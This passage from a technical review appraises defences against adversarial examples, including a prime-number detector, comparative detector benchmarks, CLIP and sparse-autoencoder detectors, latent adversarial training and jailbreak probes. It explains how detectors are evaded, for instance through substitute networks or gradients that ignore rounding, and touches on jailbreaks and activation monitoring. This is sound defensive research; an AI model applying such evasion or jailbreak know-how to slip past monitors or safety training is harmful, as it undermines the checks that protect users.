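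A defender may also be able to train the model after the test inputs arrive. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combines this approach, called transduction, with rejection. Let x be a clean image, z its attacked version at a distance of up to ε, and q the point a third of the way from x to z. Suppose a classifier correctly labels everything within ε/3 of q, and the defender rejects z if any point within ε/3 of z gets a different label from z. The point two thirds of the way from x to z is within ε/3 of both q and z, so the classifier labels it correctly. If z gets a different label from that point, the defender rejects z. Otherwise, z's label is correct.

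This requires only that some classifier be robust at 2ε/3, whereas the earlier guarantee for transduction without rejection required one robust at 2ε. The amount of training data needed also grows much more slowly with the complexity of the classifier than it does with rejection alone. However, the defender sees z but not q, so the method may fail to find a suitable classifier.

Palumbo and colleagues also built a practical version, which had 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They compare this with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier at the same budget. Tramèr's theorem suggests a stricter comparison with classifiers at 4/255, where the best robust accuracy was already about 79% in 2021. The theorem does not strictly apply to a model that learns from its test inputs, but the practical benefit of rejection is less clear than the first comparison suggests.

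### A detector based on prime numbers

A defender can also try to keep part of the defence secret. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) applied the cryptographic principle that the attacker may know the method but not the key. They did not address full white-box attacks, in which the attacker also knows the key.

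Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, describe their detector as the first with a rigorous theory of when detection must succeed. It compares an image's neighbours in the embedding space before and after a transformation of the pixels that uses a secret key. The transformation multiplies each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 10ᵏ and rounds it down to a whole number. It then replaces that number with the nearest prime below or above it, depending on a secret bit for that pixel. With k = 2, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41.

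The idea is that an attack moves the embedding into another class but has much less effect on the rounded pixels. The detector measures the mismatch at two scales. The local scale uses the image's eight nearest neighbours in each space, and the global scale uses three cluster centres computed from clean training images. Each scale provides three features, which makes six in total:

- the difference in how the neighbours are arranged in the two spaces
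- the difference in how their class labels are arranged
- the difference in the mix of labels, measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two mixes are identical

The first two features use the Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) distance, which can compare groups of points in different spaces. It matches the points so that distances within one group differ as little as possible from the corresponding distances in the other, then averages the squared differences. If two neighbours are 5 apart in the embedding space and their matches are 2 apart in the prime space, that pair contributes (5 − 2)² = 9. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, then uses the six features to label the image clean or adversarial.

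### The separation theorem

Kaul and colleagues prove an upper limit on the GW distance for clean images and a lower limit for attacked ones. If the limit for attacked images is higher than the limit for clean ones, a threshold between them separates the two groups. The limits hold with high probability, but not for every image and key.

For an attacked image, the proof divides the K nearest neighbours in the embedding space into an inner and an outer group, with a share θ in the outer group. Let γ be the gap between the two groups' distances from the image, and D the largest distance between any two of its neighbours in the prime space. Then

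GW² ≥ 2θ(1 − θ)(γ − D)²

if γ is larger than D. Otherwise the lower limit is zero, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

This condition is hard to meet. For clean images, the upper limit is 4(1 − 1/K)(U + V)², where U and V limit the neighbours' distances from the image in the two spaces. With K = 8 neighbours and U = V = 1, this is 14. Even with θ = 1/2, which gives the highest lower limit, γ would have to exceed D by more than 5.3 to guarantee separation. A corresponding result covers attacks that reduce the mismatch, but it also applies only when the limits do not overlap.

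The attack illustrated in the paper has a γ of 3.567. For a CIFAR-10 image, D would be below 3.567 only if the neighbours' rounded pixels typically differed by less than about 16/255. Separate photographs usually differ by more, so the lower limit in this example would be zero unless the distances in the prime space are rescaled.

Kaul and colleagues assume that the average squared movement of the embedding is at most dσ²ε², where d is the number of pixel values and σ is a constant. They conclude that the separation grows in proportion to dσ²ε², but an upper limit on movement can't ensure that an attack moves the embedding far.

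The paper's own estimate of γ shrinks as the movement grows. It starts with the gap for the clean image and subtracts twice the movement, and another 2 if the label changes. With a clean gap of 5, a changed label and a movement of 1, γ is at least 5 − 2 − 2 = 1. If the movement is 2, the estimate drops to zero. Some of the proofs also assume that the attacked image keeps the same nearest neighbours, although the detector is meant to catch images that have moved to a different class.

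The guarantee therefore does not cover every change within the budget. A separate theorem links the budget to the rounding, but it proves only that some allowed change alters a rounded pixel, which does not ensure that the attack is detected. The theory also covers only the local features. A detector using only those features was 62.5% to 76.2% accurate on four attacks, compared with 97% to 98% using all six features.

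### Tests of the prime detector

On CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer ResNet, the full detector correctly labelled more than 95% of images as clean or adversarial for 12 of 13 attacks. The exception was Gaussian blur, where accuracy was 85.7% and the detector flagged only 73% of the blurred images. Blur changes both spaces in similar ways, so it creates less of a mismatch between them.

Accuracy on ImageNet was 95.6% to 97.8%. A detector trained only on FGSM and PGD was 93.5% to 97.5% accurate on four other attacks. Accuracy was 83% to 91% on attacked images for two vision-language models, LLaVA and Qwen. The detector takes 0.12 seconds per image.

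It is unclear how much the primes contribute. At k = 4, neighbouring primes are at most 36 apart, so the rounding moves a pixel by no more than 0.0036, slightly less than one step of 1/255. Any change of a whole step therefore alters the rounded value, and the prime space is close to the space of ordinary pixels. Accuracy also stayed between 95.4% and 95.7% for k from 3 to 8, although at k = 8 the rounding moves a pixel by about two millionths at most. But accuracy fell from 94% to about 62% when Kaul and colleagues replaced the primes with evenly spaced, logarithmic or Fibonacci values. This drop is hard to explain unless those values were much further apart.

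The adaptive tests assumed an attacker who knew everything except the secret bits. The attacker tried to change the label while keeping both the embedding and the rounded pixels close to those of the clean image, averaged over many guesses of those bits. A second version of the attack gave twice as much weight to the embedding. Detection accuracy was between 84% and 90% on CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale images.

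These attacks were probably not the strongest available. The label depends on the embedding, so keeping the embedding close to the original makes the label harder to change. An attacker could instead imitate the embedding of a natural image from another class, as Sabour and colleagues did, or try to lower the detector's score directly. The rounding barely alters the image, so the attacker could ignore it when calculating gradients. Kaul and colleagues report no test against an attacker who has the key.

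Tramèr's check supports this caution. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the system either labelled a clean image correctly or flagged an attacked one for 94.1% of images. If half the images were clean, robust accuracy with detection would be at least 88%, which implies a classifier with at least 88% robust accuracy at 4/255. The adaptive results are less surprising. They give a lower estimate of 61% to 73%, after allowing for the roughly 7% of clean images that the classifier mislabels. Ordinary classifiers can match that at 4/255 if the adaptive attacks also used a budget of 8/255.

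The theorem applies even to a detector with a secret key, because once the key is fixed, the detector is an ordinary function of the image. If it caught every attack within 8/255, its owner could use the slow search to classify images robustly at 4/255. This would not follow if the detector stopped only attackers without the key, because changes that fool it could exist without those attackers being able to find them. But at k = 4, the key affects each pixel by less than one step, so an attacker may not need to know it.

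## How well detectors carry over to new attacks and data, according to reviews

Nearly every detection rate in the earlier sections comes from the researchers who designed the detector, and each group chose its own networks, attacks and thresholds. This makes it hard to tell which detector is better, or whether any would work in other settings. A review can help by testing several detectors under the same conditions, as Aldahdooh and colleagues did with eight detectors on four datasets. Many surveys only collect published figures, which doesn't make them easier to compare.

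### Supervised and unsupervised detectors

Reviews usually divide detectors by their training data. Supervised detectors train on clean images and on adversarial examples from known attacks, while unsupervised detectors train only on clean images and flag inputs that differ too much from them. Aldahdooh and colleagues classify kernel density, LID and the Mahalanobis detector as supervised, and NIC and the neighbour score of Carrara and colleagues as unsupervised.

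A supervised detector can learn exactly how an attack disturbs the embedding, but it may miss attacks that disturb it differently. An unsupervised detector doesn't depend on known attacks, but without examples of which differences matter, it may also flag harmless noise or image compression. Aldahdooh and colleagues recommend more work on unsupervised detectors because a defender can't know every attack in advance.

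Some detectors can be classed as either supervised or unsupervised. LID, for example, compares an image with clean neighbours and needs adversarial examples only to train the logistic regression at the end. Aldahdooh and colleagues list it as supervised but later use it as an example of the unsupervised approach.

### Eight detectors under the same attacks

Three of the eight detectors were supervised: LID, kernel density combined with uncertainty, and natural scene statistics (NSS), which looks for unusual patterns in the pixels. The other five trained on clean images:

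- NIC, which compares activations in successive layers
- deep neural rejection (DNR), which trains new classifiers on hidden layers and rejects inputs when their confidence is low
- SFAD, a similar method that also measures uncertainty and checks whether its answer agrees with the original classifier's
- feature squeezing, which checks whether the answer changes when the image has fewer colours or less detail
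- MagNet, which rebuilds the image with a network trained on clean images and flags large errors

Aldahdooh and colleagues designed SFAD themselves, so their comparison is not fully independent.

The table gives averages over 18 white-box attack settings on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 89.1% clean accuracy. The detection rates include only adversarial images that fooled the classifier.

| Detector | Trained on | Detection rate | False positive rate |
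|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | Clean images | 78.7% | 10.1% |
| LID | The attack being tested | 67.1% | 10.0% |
| SFAD | Clean images | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| NSS | PGD | 47.9% | 6.6% |
| Density and uncertainty | The attack being tested | 46.3% | 3.9% |
| Feature squeezing | Clean images | 43.9% | 5.1% |
| DNR | Clean images | 27.2% | 10.0% |
| MagNet | Clean images | 10.1% | 0.8% |

The ranking is only approximate because the detectors' false positive rates differ. Flagging 10% of inputs at random would catch 10% of attacks, so DNR's 27.2% is weak. NIC is the best of the eight, but most of its alarms would still be false where attacks are rare.

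The averages also hide large differences between attacks. LID caught 99.2% of PGD images with an L∞ budget of 16/255, but none from a weak version of PGD that limits the sum of the pixel changes. Its false positive rate ranged from 0% to 24.7%, depending on which attack it was trained on.

These attackers had the classifier's weights but did not know a detector was in place. An attacker who knows about a detector can always ignore it and do at least as well, so the low detection rates are strong evidence against the detectors, while the high rates are much weaker evidence in their favour. LID and the density detector were also trained on the same attack used to test them, which gave them an advantage.

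The results for NSS show more clearly how detection changes with the attack, because NSS was trained only on PGD with an L∞ limit. At a limit of 16/255, it caught 93.2% of PGD images and 99.9% of FGSM images. But when PGD used an L2 limit of 0.25, NSS caught only 7.4%, barely above its false positive rate of 6.6%. NSS examines pixels rather than embeddings, but other supervised detectors may have the same problem.

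### Comparison with the original claims

Aldahdooh and colleagues also grade the results in the original papers. They put LID in the top band, for average detection rates of 90% to 100%, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. In their own tests, LID's average detection rates were 76.1% on MNIST, 67.1% on CIFAR-10 and 58.5% on SVHN.

Much of this gap may come from comparing different measures. The five CIFAR-10 results that Ma and colleagues reported for LID are AUROC values, which average 0.92. The grade seems to be based on reading that average as a detection rate. If the suspicion scores of clean and adversarial images follow bell curves of equal width, a detection rate of 67.1% at 10.0% false positives corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.89. The conversion is rough because the rates are averages over very different attacks, but it suggests that LID did nearly as well as in the original tests.

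The same conversion gives an AUROC of about 0.88 for density and uncertainty, slightly above the 0.855 that Feinman and colleagues reported. The original figures for these two detectors may therefore be correct. A detector with an AUROC near 0.9 can still miss a third of attacks while flagging a tenth of clean images.

MagNet's original results are also hard to compare with those of Aldahdooh and colleagues, who tested only its detector. MagNet's designers reported stopping at least 80% of CIFAR-10 attacks, but they counted an attack as stopped if MagNet either detected it or restored the correct label. DNR did about as well as its designers had reported, which was below 50% on CIFAR-10.

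NIC's average was slightly below the original figures, which were at least 80%. Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute the difference to not tuning NIC's many small classifiers, which would have taken too long.

### From digits to photographs

Most of the detectors did worse on photographs than on handwritten digits. The table gives average white-box detection rates on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

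| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 99.8% | 78.7% | 85.7% | 100% |
| LID | 76.1% | 67.1% | 58.5% | 45.9% |
| SFAD | 90.0% | 51.7% | 49.8% | 35.5% |
| Density and uncertainty | 53.0% | 46.3% | 48.7% | 30.6% |
| Feature squeezing | 94.6% | 43.9% | 35.1% | 28.6% |
| MagNet | 78.7% | 10.1% | 40.4% | 1.2% |

Attack settings differed between datasets, with budgets as high as 128/255 for digits, so the averages don't isolate the effect of the images. DeepFool allows a fairer comparison because it searches for the smallest successful change instead of using a fixed budget. LID caught 93.3% of DeepFool images on MNIST, 63.6% on CIFAR-10 and 30.9% on Tiny ImageNet, with false positive rates of 0.1%, 6.1% and 17.7%, respectively.

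Aldahdooh and colleagues suggest that noise in photographs blurs the difference between clean and adversarial images. The detector's fixed threshold may also be part of the cause. For five of the 17 attacks on Tiny ImageNet, LID's logistic regression labelled every image as clean, including the adversarial ones. A lower threshold might have caught some of these attacks, but with false alarms.

LID sometimes works on larger images. In an experiment on full-size ImageNet photographs in the paper that introduced NIC, LID detected 82% of attacks on average, with about 14.5% false positives.

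NIC caught every attacked image from all 17 white-box attacks on Tiny ImageNet, which is surprising because it missed almost half the images from some of these attack types on CIFAR-10. A perfect score can arise if clean and attacked images go through different processing before they reach the detector, so the test is worth repeating with separate code.

### Attacks made on another network

An attacker without the classifier's weights can attack a substitute network instead. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested this with a substitute for the CIFAR-10 classifier that differed from it only by one dropout layer, which switches off random units during training. They used the same detectors as before and again counted only images that fooled the original classifier.

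The table compares the 17 attack settings run on both networks. The last column gives the average for four attacks that use only the classifier's outputs. LID and the density detector were trained separately on each of those four attacks.

| Detector | Original network | Substitute network | Outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 80.2% | Not tested | 58.2% |
| LID | 66.2% | 30.4% | 88.8% |
| SFAD | 49.1% | 65.5% | 93.0% |
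| NSS | 48.0% | 46.8% | 22.8% |
| Density and uncertainty | 45.6% | 26.0% | 33.5% |
| Feature squeezing | 41.9% | 44.5% | 47.9% |

LID's detection rate fell by more than half, and to nearly zero for some attacks. It detected 94.4% of PGD images at 8/255 generated with the original network, but only 2.8% of those generated with the substitute. The density detector's rate fell from 92.3% to 1.9%.

PGD probably pushes an embedding far past the class boundary in the network it attacks, but less far in a different network. A detector trained on the larger disturbance could miss the smaller one. This would explain why the unsupervised detectors showed no similar drop. Whatever the cause, an attacker who trained a similar classifier could evade the detector without knowing about it.

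The best detector also depends on the attack. NIC did best on white-box attacks, but SFAD and LID were far better against attacks that used only the network's outputs. Aldahdooh and colleagues expected NIC to do about as well on images from the substitute network as on white-box attacks, but checking this would have taken too much computation. They conclude that no detector or other defence is robust yet, and suggest combining several detectors.

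### A survey without experiments

Chattopadhyay and colleagues cover more types of defence, but rely on published results. They sort defences for image classification into five groups: those that modify the model, retrain it, process the image first or target patches, and all others. Their survey also covers object detection, where a system finds and labels objects in an image.

The survey concludes that each defence works against particular attacks and that none covers every threat. Tests by Aldahdooh and colleagues support this. But the survey is less reliable as a guide to which defences work, because it sometimes repeats claims that later attacks disproved.

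The clearest example is defensive distillation. The survey repeats the original claim that fewer than 0.5% of attacks succeeded against it, and a diagram lists it as effective against white-box attacks. The passage does not mention that Carlini and Wagner later defeated it, whereas Aldahdooh and colleagues note that other researchers broke the method. The survey also describes the trapdoor defence (the Honeypot detector above) as accurate against leading attacks and reports encouraging results against adaptive ones, although Bryniarski and colleagues had already defeated it in 2021.

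The survey's tables list one "best performance" for each defence, so a result on handwritten digits can appear beside one on ImageNet. Some rows are also inconsistent. The row for Defense-GAN, which rebuilds images with a generative model, lists only MNIST and a set of clothing pictures as test data but gives a best result of 49.3% on CIFAR-10.

The survey is more useful on patches, which Tramèr's theorem does not cover. One of the defences it describes, PatchGuard++, uses a network in which each number in the embedding depends on only a small area of the image, so a small patch can alter only a few of them. PatchGuard++ masks different parts of the embedding in turn and compares the resulting predictions.

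Suppose the network classifies every masked version of a clean cat image as "cat". If an attacker adds a patch, at least one mask will cover all the numbers the patch can affect, so the network will still classify that version as "cat". If its overall answer is now "dog", the disagreement reveals the attack. This works even if the attacker knows about the defence, provided the patch is no larger than the defence assumes.

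### Sixteen detectors for unfamiliar inputs

The Mahalanobis detector was not among the eight that Aldahdooh and colleagues tested. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) compares it with 15 other out-of-distribution detectors, which look for inputs unlike the training data. All 16 work with an existing classifier without retraining it. As in the tests by Aldahdooh and colleagues, the attacks targeted only the classifier.

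The table gives AUROC values for some of these detectors on ImageNet with a 50-layer ResNet. FGSM and PGD had a budget of 4/255. The patch attack could change the pixels in a 60 × 60 square by any amount.

| Detector | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.9995 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Variant of Mahalanobis | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
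| Highest class probability | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Highest class score | 0.001 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.11 |

On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector was almost perfect against PGD but no better than guessing against DeepFool. Lee and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.916 for DeepFool on CIFAR-10, but it was trained on adversarial examples and combined several layers. Lorenz and colleagues measured 0.80 on CIFAR-10, so part of the drop on ImageNet may come from the change of dataset and network.

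Nine of the 16 detectors had an AUROC below 0.01 for PGD, so nearly every attacked image looked more normal than nearly every clean one. Many of these detectors treat a high class score as a sign of a familiar image, and PGD can raise the score of the wrong class above the scores that clean images usually get. A defender could flag unusually high scores instead, but against DeepFool this would lower the AUROC for the highest class score from 0.63 to 0.37, which is worse than guessing.

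Lorenz and colleagues also mapped which parts of each image most influenced the classifier's output. DeepFool often changed these maps very little, so the images it produces may be hard to detect because they disturb the network less. On ImageNet with the 50-layer ResNet, no detector had an AUROC above 0.66 for DeepFool.

They recommend testing every new out-of-distribution detector against strong attacks, and on larger datasets and networks than CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet. Adaptive attacks come last in their plan, and they don't consider resistance to such attacks the ultimate goal for this type of detector. That is reasonable for a detector meant to catch unfamiliar inputs, but it would leave open whether the detector is secure.

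### The 2025 face-recognition challenge

A competition can test detectors on attacks that the detectors' designers have not seen. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes one for face recognition, where a system compares the embeddings of two photographs to decide whether they show the same person. An attacker can avoid recognition by moving a face's embedding away from those of other photographs of the same person, or impersonate someone else by moving it towards that person's embedding.

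The teams trained their detectors on ten kinds of attack and did not know which ones the final test would use. The organisers created the attacks on a separate face-recognition network, without aiming to evade the detectors. They described the test attacks as unseen, but one of the four, PI-FGSM, was also in the training data. The three new attacks were another variant of FGSM, a change to the most significant bits of pixel values, and a grid of black lines drawn over the face.

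The winning detector, from the BioLab team, missed 0.19% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean images, with an AUROC of 0.9995. It is a small convolutional network that examines the image rather than the face-recognition system's embedding. It learned to tell the ten attacks apart during training, and it tests an image by adding up the scores for all ten.

This is a good result for supervised detection, but other entries did less well on new attacks. Team-Roma's detector had an overall AUROC of 0.989 but only 0.773 for the black grid. The threshold also mattered. A second BioLab entry with the same design but a different training time and threshold missed slightly fewer attacks and wrongly flagged 17% of clean images.

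The black grid and the bit changes are visible, so they test detectors on damaged images more than on subtle attacks. The challenge also does not show how well the winner would do against an attacker who had studied it.

Another part of the competition tested whether face-recognition systems could give correct answers under attack. The winning system blurred each photograph before computing its embedding. Attempts to avoid recognition succeeded 14% of the time with the new variant of FGSM and 71% of the time with the black grid. A system trained on PGD attacks came last, but it had an error rate of 39% even on unaltered faces, so its result is weak evidence about adversarial training in general. Tremoço and colleagues suggest combining detection with more robust recognition.

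### Moving a detector to a new network

A detector that uses embeddings may stop working after a classifier upgrade, since the new network will arrange its embeddings differently. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tried to transfer the detector without training a new one from scratch.

Their detector takes activations from four stages of a network and converts each set into a list of 128 numbers. A small graph network then examines how the four lists relate to one another and gives a suspicion score. When the classifier changes, GraphRectify keeps this graph network and trains a new conversion step. It also runs the old classifier on the same image and uses its lists to correct the new ones:

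v′ = v + 0.1 × tanh(R(v, u)),

where v is a list from the new network, u is the matching list from the old one and R is a small trained network. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so no number can change by more than 0.1.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested transfers between two sizes of ResNet and from a ResNet to MobileNetV2, which has a different design. They used the image datasets CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, and attacks designed to fool the classifier and the detector at the same time, with an L∞ limit of 8/255. The table gives average AUROC values. The percentages show how much of the training data was available for the new network.

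| Method | 1% | 5% | 100% | Average over all data amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector without adaptation | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.299 |
| New detector trained from scratch | 0.789 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.840 |
| GraphRectify | 0.764 | 0.878 | 0.918 | 0.877 |

Without adaptation, the old detector did worse than guessing. GraphRectify did better on average than training from scratch, especially for the change to MobileNetV2, where it scored 0.850 compared with 0.781. With only 1% of the data (420 images for CIFAR-10), training from scratch did better.

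The comparison may favour GraphRectify. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the new detector trained for five passes of at most 20 batches each, while the graph network that GraphRectify reused had already trained for ten such passes on the old classifier. On average, the new detector did no better with all the data than with 5% of it, so longer training might have helped. But the difference in training does not fully explain the results, because GraphRectify's largest advantage was on SVHN, where the new detector trained for 30 passes.

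The attacks may also have been too weak. Vashagh and Razavi-Far block gradients from passing through the old network's lists, even when the detector is in use. If they left this block in place during the attacks, the attacker would have had incomplete gradients, the same problem that made CLIPure look robust. Without the old network's lists, GraphRectify's average AUROC was 0.819, below that of the detector trained from scratch.

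The results also show one of the warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues, which is that a single-step attack works better than iterative ones. GraphRectify's AUROC was 0.836 against single-step FGSM, but 0.874 against 20-step PGD and 0.912 against a 100-step attack. The longer attacks may have optimized more for fooling the classifier and less for evading the detector. The researchers gave the two goals equal weight in every test, so trying other weights would be a simple way to check this.

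Even if the AUROC values are right, the detector still needs a new threshold after the switch to a new classifier. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, GraphRectify correctly labelled 70.8% of images as clean or adversarial, compared with 66.5% for the detector trained from scratch. GraphRectify also has to run both the old and new classifiers on every image, which reduces the benefit of upgrading to a faster network.

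## Do embedding-based defences work better in large pretrained models?

Most of the detectors compared so far use the embeddings of classifiers trained on a single dataset, which may be one reason they transfer badly. CLIP's image encoder learned from 400 million varied images. If its embeddings capture more of what ordinary images have in common, a detector built on them should need fewer examples of attacks and detect new attacks more reliably. Robust CLIP encoders and test-time corrections rely on the same embeddings but change the encoder or the input, which a detector does not.

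### Adapting CLIP to detect attacks

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, tested this idea on photographs of faces. Their detector passes CLIP's image embedding f through a small trained network A and mixes the result with the original:

f* = αA(f) + (1 − α)f.

If α is 0.2, the new embedding f* keeps 80% of the old one. The detector compares f* with two text embeddings, one for "clean" and one for "adversarial". Each text starts with a few trainable vectors in place of ordinary words.

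Training used 1,999 clean faces and 1,000 images from each of eight attacks. The detector was at least 99.8% accurate on every attack. In a test with FGSM, it scored 99.87%, compared with 97.92% for an 18-layer ResNet with 19 times as many trainable parameters. A version trained only on FGSM was at least 98.4% accurate on six of the other attacks, but 94.5% on TIPIM, which hides a person's identity.

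These accuracies are a poor measure of false alarms. The accuracies and the paper's F1 scores, which give clean and attacked images equal weight, are consistent with a test set in which only about 7% of the images were clean. If so, an overall error rate of 0.13% could mean that the detector wrongly flags almost 2% of clean faces. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector.

### Sparse autoencoders

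A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the embedding from that list. In simplified form,

z = top_k(Eh) and ĥ = Dz,

where h is the embedding, E and D are trained matrices, and top_k keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖². Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to represent something specific. Olson and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, found that such features are meaningful in vision models and can help to detect unfamiliar images.

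*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses them to detect attacks on a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL. The detector, SAEgis, has 32,768 features, of which 64 can be active for each image token (a token here is a vector for one part of the image). It gives each feature a score for each image:

score = highest activation × ln(1 + number of tokens where the feature is active).

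A feature that peaks at 3 and is active on nine tokens scores 3 × ln 10, or 6.9, while one that peaks at 5 on a single token scores 5 × ln 2, or 3.5. SAEgis selects the 256 features whose average score rises most from clean to attacked images. For a new image, it counts how many of these features are active per token, and flags the image if the count is above the 98th percentile for clean images. The full version averages the counts from three layers.

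The table compares SAEgis with two other detectors on three recent or widely used attacks. One detector compares ordinary embeddings with the average clean embedding and the average attacked embedding. The other, PIP, examines the model's attention when it answers an irrelevant question about the image. The false positive rates are calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures.

| Detector | Same dataset: detected | Same dataset: false positives | New dataset: detected | New dataset: false positives |
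|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average embeddings | 98.6% | 2% | 99.9% | 47% |
| PIP | 92.4% | 2% | 70.4% | 2% |
| SAEgis | 97.0% | 2% | 96.2% | 8% |

Testing on the new datasets meant switching from everyday photographs to medical images, or the reverse. SAEgis performed best after this switch, but its false positive rate still averaged four times the intended 2% and reached 22% in one case. The simple detector used the same pretrained model and wrongly flagged almost half the clean images, so pretraining alone does not make a detector reliable on new data.

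SAEgis was less reliable against new attacks when it used a single layer. On one dataset, the version that used only the layer connecting the vision encoder to the language model caught 95% of images from an attack called M-Attack when it had been trained on that attack, but only 35% when it had been trained on an older one. In the second test, the first layer of the vision encoder caught 91%, and the three layers together caught 99%.

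SAEgis is based on the idea that the autoencoder learns the patterns of clean images and attacks deviate from them. If so, it should also reconstruct attacked embeddings less accurately than clean ones, but the error was almost the same for both. The evidence of an attack seems to be in which features are active. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) also supports using these features, which it found worked better than raw activations for monitoring language models when little computation was available at test time.

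### VoteAlign

*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) aims for far fewer false alarms by adding a second test, because no threshold on the suspicion score alone can separate some clean images from attacked ones. For example, if a clean image scores 5 and an attacked one scores 4, any threshold that catches the attack also flags the clean image.

It takes CLIP's embeddings from three depths of the image encoder. Three small networks turn them into suspicion scores, and VoteAlign puts these on a common scale and averages them to give S(x). A separate linear classifier gives a second score, d(x), from the same embeddings. VoteAlign flags an image only if

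S(x) > τ and d(x) > 0.

In the example, it can flag only the attacked image if d is positive for that image and negative for the clean one. When Wan and Yang trained the system ten times, the second test removed 62% of the false alarms and raised the average number of missed attacks only from 1.6 to 1.8 out of 3,066.

They set τ with 50,000 clean ImageNet photographs and measured false alarms on another 100,000. The table gives detection rates for successful attacks with a budget of 3/255. GeoLID adapts local intrinsic dimensionality to CLIP, CSR is the check that triggers contrastive spectral rectification, and TTP measures how CLIP responds to padding around the image. APGD-DLR is a form of PGD with a different loss.

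| Detector | False positive rate | PGD | APGD-DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoLID | 0.096% | 22.3% | 12.6% | 26.7% |
| CSR | 0.099% | 76.6% | 18.6% | 99.0% |
| TTP | 0.089% | 95.6% | 59.1% | 99.6% |
| VoteAlign | 0.027% | 99.97% | 99.5% | 100% |

All four detectors use the same encoder, so most of the difference comes from how they use its embeddings. Training set size doesn't explain the gap between VoteAlign, which was trained on 8,000 pairs of clean and attacked images, and GeoLID, which was trained on 256. When VoteAlign was trained on 256 pairs, it still missed only about ten of the 3,066 PGD attacks.

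Because VoteAlign's false positive rate is so low, it would raise about 1,270 alarms on a million inputs containing 1,000 attacks, and 79% of those alarms would be real. For the earlier detector with a 5% false positive rate, less than 2% would be real. VoteAlign also worked on photographs of food and textures and on satellite images without a new threshold. It caught every attack on them and flagged at most 0.25% of clean images, whereas GeoLID flagged 57% of the clean satellite images. VoteAlign adds 2.6 milliseconds per image.

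Tramèr's check doesn't rule out these results. CLIP classified about 61% of the test images correctly, so a detector that caught every attack at 3/255 would imply that a classifier can reach about 61% robust accuracy at 1.5/255. ΔCLIP already reaches 60% on ImageNet at 4/255. But the attackers in these tests knew only the classifier, and Wan and Yang limit their conclusion to such attacks. They also reused test images from earlier reports, which may make the results slightly optimistic.

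### Word substitutions

An attacker can change a pixel by one step in 255, but text has no equally small steps. A language model looks up a fixed vector for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A slightly altered vector usually matches no token, so nobody could type it. Attackers instead swap whole words, such as "superb" for "splendid" in a film review, and try to keep the meaning the same. The perturbation budget may then limit how many words they can change.

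A swap can still move the embedding of the whole text a long way, and it may produce a combination of words that people rarely write. Density estimates can help detect such texts. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2022) fitted a Gaussian distribution to the embeddings of each class and flagged texts with a low density for the class the model had chosen. The method is similar to the Mahalanobis detector, but it first reduces the number of dimensions and keeps outliers from distorting the covariance. It had the highest AUROC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model.

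### Latent adversarial training

Training a language model on text attacks is slow because the attacks are hard to find. With 50,000 possible tokens, a passage of 20 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ versions. Hidden states, as researchers often call a language model's embeddings, can change gradually, so PGD works on them directly. Latent adversarial training therefore perturbs the hidden states instead of the words:

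min_θ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(g(h(x) + δ), y),

where h and g are the parts of the model below and above a chosen layer. For a chat model, x might be a harmful request and y a refusal. The inner search looks for the change δ that does most to prevent the refusal, and training then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses anyway.

Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested latent adversarial training on image classification, text classification and text generation. It usually improved both resistance to new attacks and performance on clean data compared with ordinary adversarial training. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, found that latent adversarial training made models more resistant to jailbreaks than a leading method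 that trains on text attacks, and used orders of magnitude less computation.

Adversarial training on hidden states still takes more compute than normal training, because each step of the search for a perturbation runs forwards and backwards through the upper layers. The perturbation limit, ε, is also hard to choose, because a distance between hidden states has no visible meaning in the way that a limit of 8/255 per pixel does. If ε is too large, the model trains on states that no text could produce, which may make it refuse harmless requests.

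### Linear probes for hostile prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model give help that its safety training would normally prevent. A monitor for jailbreaks looks for signs of harmful content in the hidden states rather than for a small perturbation, because a jailbreak does not have to be a slightly altered harmless prompt or have an unusual embedding.

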